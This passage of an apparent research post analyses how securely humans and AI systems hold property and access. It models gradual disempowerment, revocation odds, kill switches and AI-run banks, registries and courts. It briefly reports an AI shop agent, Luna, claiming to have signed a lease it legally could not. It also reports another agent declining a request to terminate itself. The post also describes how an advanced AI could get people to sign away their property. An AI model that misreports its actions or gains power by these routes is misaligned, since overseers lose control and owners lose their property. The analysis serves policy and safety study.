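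A rule cancelling human property claims would be easy to apply, because banks already check their customers' identities and would know which were human. But after decades of shared business, AI systems might have lent money to humans and own shares in companies that depend on human customers, so cancelling human claims would damage the systems' own wealth. This is why Assadi emphasizes a slow takeoff, in which AI systems come to depend on human law before any of them could overthrow it.

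### Keeping title and losing influence

Owners can lose influence even if nobody revokes their property. Suppose humans own the whole economy, and in each round of investment 1% of what they still own passes to AI systems, which keep and reinvest it. The AI systems might gain this 1% by spotting opportunities that human investors don't understand. After $n$ rounds, humans own $0.99^n$ of the economy, so their share halves in about 69 rounds and falls to a tenth in about 230. Halving takes about 69 years if a round lasts a year, but less than six years if faster growth shortens a round to a month.

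The owners could still become much richer. If the economy grew by 10% each round, after 69 rounds they would own half of an economy about 720 times as large, making them about 360 times as rich as they were at the start. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "relative disempowerment". People might live very well while most economic activity served purposes they hadn't chosen and couldn't understand.

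How fast the owners' share falls depends on what newcomers take. If newcomers took 1% of each round's growth, rather than 1% of everything the owners had, the owners' share in the same economy would take about 760 rounds to halve. If they took half of the growth, which is plausible when new industries are replacing old ones, it would take about 15 rounds.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that today's inequality would become permanent once AI systems do all the work, including starting companies, and everyone has an equally good AI adviser, because all fortunes would then grow at the same rate. This would require everyone to be able to invest in everything. But David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, noted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that ordinary investors had no direct way to buy shares in privately held AI companies such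 as Anthropic.

Duvenaud compares humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and he believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. The timing doesn't fit very well, because landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very rich in about 1880, a century after the first factories, according to W. D. Rubinstein's *Men of Property* (1981). Families with coal under their fields or land in central London did extremely well.

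Most of the decline came later. Cheap American grain pushed farm rents down, and a Parliament that answered to many more voters raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919. The aristocracy's history is therefore good evidence that owners of an old kind of wealth can fall behind. It also suggests that this may happen slowly, and that the outcome depends heavily on what they own.

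As long as the law prevents AI systems from owning property, anything some humans lose goes to other humans, so humans as a group keep title to everything. They can still lose effective control. Shareholders already struggle to supervise managers who know more than they do, and would struggle more if AI systems ran companies faster than anyone could follow. If AI systems could own property, as Assadi, Salib and Goldstein propose, humans would begin to lose title as well. The protection they propose against sudden confiscation would therefore make gradual dilution of human ownership more likely.

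Taxes could turn a smaller share into a real loss. Duvenaud observes that property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. Suppose AI companies want land for power stations and bid the price of a $500,000 plot up to $50 million. A 1% annual tax would rise from $5,000 to $500,000, and an owner whose income hadn't kept up would have to sell. The owner would receive $50 million, but if other land had risen as much, the money would buy only a similar plot with a similar tax bill.

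### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments protect people partly because they need them to pay taxes, work in government offices, and serve in the police and army. Soldiers may refuse to defend a government that treats citizens badly enough. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on the profits from AI could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace many officials and soldiers. Elections might continue, but a government would lose much less by ignoring what voters and owners wanted.

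Oil states are a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxpayers. In November 2017 the Saudi government detained hundreds of princes and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. It later said it had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements, mostly without trials. Norway also earns a lot from oil, and its citizens' property is among the safest in the world. But Norway already had strong courts and an elected parliament when it found oil in 1969.

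The contrast suggests that protections can survive when a government comes to need its citizens less, provided the protections are in place first. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and police, so its example can't show what would happen if a government needed people for almost nothing.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the worry that human ownership would not survive may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people who do little paid work, especially the elderly. Rich taxpayers also support a legal system that punishes any of them who cheats, and they could continue to do so after human labour had lost its value. The elderly are a favourable example for this argument, though, because they vote and most workers expect to be old one day.

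Trammell and Ho concede that a shock could upset such an arrangement, so they compare ways of giving people firmer control. A basic income is close to delegated access, because the government can stop it by changing the law. Shares give citizens legal ownership, with votes and dividends that continue even if the company moves abroad. At the extreme, each citizen would own machines fitted with a device for shutting them down, so that people without jobs could stage something like a strike. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly as an illustration, since building such devices into vital equipment would be very risky. The devices would also be useless if an AI system could disable them.

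*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for all assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give governments time to strengthen protections for owners, but the same pressures would return when progress resumed. Duvenaud is less certain than his paper's title might suggest. He finds it plausible that humans will collect a small rent forever, and says only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

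### When AI systems keep the records

Some owners would be safer if AI systems ran banks' ledgers, brokers' accounts and land registries, and also decided disputes and carried out evictions. A registry that checked every transfer thoroughly would rarely accept a forged deed. A court that could decide a case in an hour might have unfrozen the Canadian protesters' accounts before their rent was due.

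But owners could lose the independent check that courts provide. Today, a court can compare a bank's record with other evidence and order the bank to restore a customer's balance. If copies of one model kept the ledger, heard the complaint and instructed the bailiffs, the same fault could affect every stage, and the customer might have a legal right to the money but no way to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that laws drafted by AI systems could become too complex for people to use alone, so an owner might need one system to explain what another had done.

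Houses would lose more of their present protection than bank deposits would, because evictions now need officers, who sometimes refuse to carry them out. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Duvenaud argues that the hard part of a coup is persuading soldiers and their commanders to accept it. With a robot army, a few people with administrators' access might be able to carry out a coup, and they could then seize a million houses almost as easily as a government now freezes a million deposits.

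A lot depends on whom or what AI systems obey. If they obey whoever has administrator access, owners might keep their property safe from AI systems but lose it to a few other people. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal to train AI systems to want to follow the law. A registry run by such a system might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened clerk would. But it would carry out a lawful expropriation just as reliably, so an owner's safety would depend almost entirely on who could change the law.

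## Who must agree before a holding is lost

A law that one official can change overnight protects an owner less than a law that two chambers and a president must agree to change. Deposits, houses and passwords differ in the same way. This makes it hard to say whether ownership and delegated access differ in kind or only in degree, because a holding can be secure in one respect and weak in another. It helps to ask seven narrower questions, which apply to any holding:

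1. How many people or organisations could revoke it?
2. Can one of them do so alone, or must several act together?
3. How fast can they act?
4. What would it cost them?
5. Do they owe the holder a reason?
6. What remedy does the holder have if they act wrongfully?
7. What does the holder keep afterwards?

The last three answers depend on legal status, which an AI system lacks, so ownership and delegated access differ in kind on these points. They differ in degree on the first four, and an AI system could do better than a person on some of those.

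### One revoker or five

Suppose five parties would each agree to revoke a holding with probability 0.2 (an invented figure), and that they decide independently. If any one of them can revoke it alone, the holder keeps it only when all five decline, which has a probability of $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so the probability of loss is about 0.67. If all five must agree, the probability of loss is $0.2^5$, or about 0.0003. Loss is about 2,100 times as likely under the first rule, even though the parties are equally willing to revoke under both.

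Now suppose all five obey the same authority, which orders the revocation with probability 0.2. Only that authority's decision then matters, however many parties have to act.

| Who must act | Chance of loss if they decide independently | Chance of loss if all follow one order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| At least three | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| All five | 0.0003 | 0.20 |

A purchase by an AI agent is close to the top row. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a digital wallet for agents from the payments company Stripe. The agent asks to buy something, the user approves the request, and the wallet issues a single-use card number or a token for that purchase. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that each token has a maximum amount, an expiry time and a named seller, and that nobody can start a payment with it after the agent's side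 has cancelled it. A card purchase goes through only if the model provider runs the model, the user approves, Stripe issues the card number, the user's bank authorises the charge and the shop accepts it. Even if each of the five refused only 1% of the time, about 5% of purchases would fail.

Repossessing a home is closer to the bottom row. In England and Wales, a mortgage lender normally needs a judge to order the owner out and, if the owner won't leave, bailiffs to enforce the order. The median time from a lender's claim to repossession was 46.7 weeks at the end of 2025, according to the UK government's *Mortgage and landlord possession statistics*.

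Bailiffs hardly make a separate decision, because they enforce nearly every valid order they receive. They add some delay, during which the owner might find the money, but little doubt about the outcome. An owner's protection depends on how many people decide for themselves, which can be far fewer than the number who take part.

### How a sanctions list turns many decisions into one

A customer whose bank closes their account can normally apply to another, so they lose access to banking altogether only if every bank refuses them. If five banks each independently turned the customer away with probability 0.2, all five would do so about once in 3,000 cases. Real customers can try more than five banks. In Britain, the nine largest providers of current accounts must offer a basic account to legal residents who don't have one, according to the UK government's *Millions of people and businesses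 protected against debanking*.

A sanctions list replaces these separate decisions with one, because every bank checks the same list and fears the same penalties. Beti Hohler, one of the sanctioned ICC judges, had been with a European bank for decades. She told members of the European Parliament that, a day after she was listed, the bank announced it was closing her account, according to JusticeInfo's *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*.

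Even an occasional common order greatly raises the chance that all five banks refuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an order to refuse that all five obey, and that otherwise they decide independently, with each bank's overall chance of refusing still 20%. The chance that all five refuse is then just over 10%, about 300 times what it would be if the banks were fully independent.

Courts can give banks back some of their independence. In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Slovenian bank that had refused a basic account to a man on OFAC's list. No court had convicted him of the offence behind the listing, and neither the EU, the United Nations nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. The Court held that a bank can't refuse such an account solely because of a foreign listing, although it may consider the listing as one factor when it assesses the customer itself. In *An OFAC Listing Alone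 Does Not Justify Refusing a Bank Account*, Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues (2026) explain that relying on the listing alone would "effectively outsource the decision" to the country that made the list.

Suppose five banks each assess a listed customer independently, and each would still have an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse would be about 33%, so the customer would have about a 67% chance of getting an account. If all five followed the list, the customer would have no chance. The real improvement is probably smaller, because fear of American penalties would influence all five assessments. The ruling also covers only individuals who want a basic payment account, and it can't release money frozen in New York.

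### Five holdings compared

AI systems already run companies on a small scale. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, lets AI agents manage shops and cafés with no human decision-makers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. At one of them, Andon Market, an agent named Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, and Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares its role to a chief executive's. But the law still requires people at several points. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's two full-time workers. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, although the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

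The table applies the seven questions to five holdings and leaves out theft. The house and the ordinary deposit are in England, and the sanctioned person's deposit is in the United States. In the last column, the holder is the AI system that manages a company, not the human who owns it. Entries in italics are judgements, and the others are based on law, official statistics or companies' published terms.

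| Question | Occupied house | Ordinary deposit | Sanctioned person's deposit | Agent's payment login | AI system's control of a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could revoke it? | Lenders, other creditors, public authorities | The bank, a court, the government | OFAC, with banks carrying out its order | The user, the wallet company, the user's bank, the model provider | The owner, the model provider, the company's bank, a court |
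| Can one act alone? | No; a lender needs a court | Yes | Yes | Yes | *Yes, though only the owner can replace the system for good* |
| How fast? | About 47 weeks for a mortgage lender | 90 days to close an account under a new contract; a freeze can be immediate | At once | *Seconds or minutes* | *Minutes to stop the system, weeks or longer to replace it* |
| What does it cost the revoker? | *A lot of time and legal fees* | *Little* | *Little for OFAC; for a bank, disobeying costs more than obeying* | *Little, unless nobody else can do the work* | *Possibly the whole business* |
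| Do they owe a reason? | Yes, in court | Yes, unless financial-crime rules prevent it | *Some explanation, but only afterwards* | No | No |
| What remedy is there? | A defence in court, then an appeal | A complaint to the ombudsman, or a lawsuit | A licence, a request for removal from the list, or a lawsuit | None | None |
| What does the holder keep? | Any money left from the sale after debts | The balance | Title | Nothing | Nothing |

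The new British rules give ordinary deposits more protection than the table shows. The bank's explanation must be "sufficiently detailed and specific", as quoted in Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). However, Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports that banks can choose whether to extend the rules to older contracts, so many existing customers may still be entitled to only two months' notice.

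A deposit is more like an agent's login than a house in the first four rows, but more like a house in the last three. This may be why both sides of the debate easily find examples. People who think of ownership as a permission can point to bank freezes, which take one decision, and people who think it differs in kind from a permission can point to land, which normally can't be taken away without a court case.

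The row on cost contains the most guesswork, and an AI system that runs a company does best there. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the payments company Klarna slowed its hiring after an AI assistant took on work that Klarna compared to that of 700 customer-service agents. Service got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive promised to rehire staff. Klarna could do this because plenty of people knew how to do the job. A company that AI systems had managed for ten years might have nobody who understood its contracts or software. The owner could still legally switch the system off at any time, but the company might not be able to run without it. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a fallback for any work they hand over to AI.

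An AI system could also lose the use of a company's money because of something the company's human owner did. Under OFAC's "50 Percent Rule", the US government blocks the property of any company in which people on the sanctions list together own half or more, even if the company isn't on the list.

Lichtenberg also describes a *Fortune* employee asking one of Andon Labs' agents to terminate itself and hand control to a human. The agent declined, but the employee had no authority over it, and a shop manager should also refuse to resign at a customer's request. Andon Labs could presumably switch the agent off without its cooperation, which is better evidence of whether the agent's access can be revoked.

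### Who gains when a holder loses

Another argument compares humans and AI systems as groups, not as single holders. When a lender repossesses a house, another person usually buys it. Fagan notes that even abandoned property gets a new owner, because the law reassigns it so that it doesn't stay ownerless. So when one person loses property, humans together usually own about as much as before. When a firm cancels an AI agent's login, control of the account returns to humans. On this argument, any one person may be easy to dispossess, but humanity isn't, whereas every revocation of an AI system's access leaves AI systems with less.

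This is right about title, since only people and their organisations can own things today, but it is less reliable about control. If a lender sells a repossessed house to a company that an AI system runs, a human still owns the company, but the AI system decides who lives in the house. Similarly, a firm that cancels one AI agent's login regains the decision about who uses the account, but it may give the same access to another agent that afternoon.

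Humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives, as Chin and colleagues point out, yet the argument also treats it as a single actor. Any firm can cut off its own agent, but withdrawing AI systems' access everywhere would require nearly every firm to act. Suppose a government asked 1,000 firms to withdraw access, and each independently had a 99% chance of complying. On average ten would not comply, and the chance that all 1,000 would is about 0.00004. AI systems as a group therefore have some of a homeowner's protection, because many people must act before either loses everything.

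A common order can overcome this protection too. A model provider could withdraw a model from every customer at once, or a law could make payment companies refuse all agents. Denton bases the idea of a payments "kill switch" partly on work by Farrell and Newman, political scientists who study how governments use a network's few central firms as "chokepoints". The same dependence on a few firms that leaves a sanctioned judge with almost no bank could also let people quickly withdraw access from many AI systems.

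### If AI systems run the intermediaries

A firm cancels its agent's access by sending instructions to a bank or a software company. If AI systems ran these companies, as they might run land registries, humans would regain control only if the systems carried out the instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". It counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, disempowerment would not be permanent in a country with AI-run banks if people could switch the systems off and run the banks themselves, even badly.

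AI-run intermediaries might also make fewer independent decisions. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has been resilient because its many institutions tend to fail for unrelated reasons, and that relying on a few similar models would lead them to make the same mistakes. They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies held 88% of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. If five banks used the same model to vet customers, all five might wrongly reject the same person without anyone ordering it.

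It is less clear how far models from different companies would make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step. These correlations don't necessarily show that the models think alike, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. If half the events happened, two people who independently chose their forecasts at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

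*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often we would expect independent models to agree. Two models can agree often just because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Dependence on the same few suppliers is a better reason to worry about AI-run banks than such agreement is.

### If people compete by giving AI systems more access

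Even if people keep the ability to withdraw AI systems' access, nobody may want to be the first to do so. Lichtenberg reported that Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told executives the main danger to established companies would come from "AI-first companies that basically have no humans in them at all". A firm that checks every payment will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Stripe's wallet currently requires a person to approve each purchase, but Hill writes that the company plans to let users choose when agents can act without approval.

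The pressure could begin well before any company runs without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Teams that leave important judgements to the assistant might win business because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders may look irresponsible if they don't replace human operators with faster and cheaper AI systems. The paper also suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, partly because human disobedience may have helped prevent nuclear war.

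Suppose five rival firms, deciding independently, would each cut back their AI systems' access with probability 0.2 if doing so had no downside, but only 0.02 if it meant losing customers to the others. The chance that all five would act falls from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 300 million. A law that bound all five would remove the disadvantage of going first. Rival countries have no common legislature, so they would need a treaty and a way to check that the others were keeping it. The argument that humans as a group can always take back control is therefore weakest when the competitors are armed states.

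### What this means for arguments about AI power

An AI agent that uses a firm's account loses access if someone freezes the account or if the firm cuts off the agent. The fragility of human property therefore doesn't support the conclusion some people draw from it, that delegated access would serve an AI system about as well as ownership. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance that someone freezes the account and, independently, a 20% chance that the firm cuts off the agent. The agent then has a 20.8% chance of losing access. If the chance of a freeze rises to 10%, the agent's risk rises to 28%.

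An AI system could still become powerful through delegated access, but for other reasons. Its principal might be unable to revoke the access without serious loss, might not know that the access still worked, or might be one of a thousand firms that would all have to act.

The fragility of human property weakens the claim that human title to everything keeps AI systems from gaining much power. Title protects an owner when other people act on it, such as a judge who orders a squatter out or a bank that pays a depositor. If AI systems did those jobs, or if everyone who did them followed the same order, a single decision could take away an owner's property.

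Owners can also give title away. *On owning galaxies*, an essay that doubts human property would survive advanced AI, argues that such an AI could get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding form. An owner's immunity doesn't cover transfers the owner signs, unless a court finds fraud or undue pressure. The answers to the seven questions wouldn't show this loss, because nobody would have revoked anything. Under current law an AI system couldn't own what people signed away, but a company it ran could.
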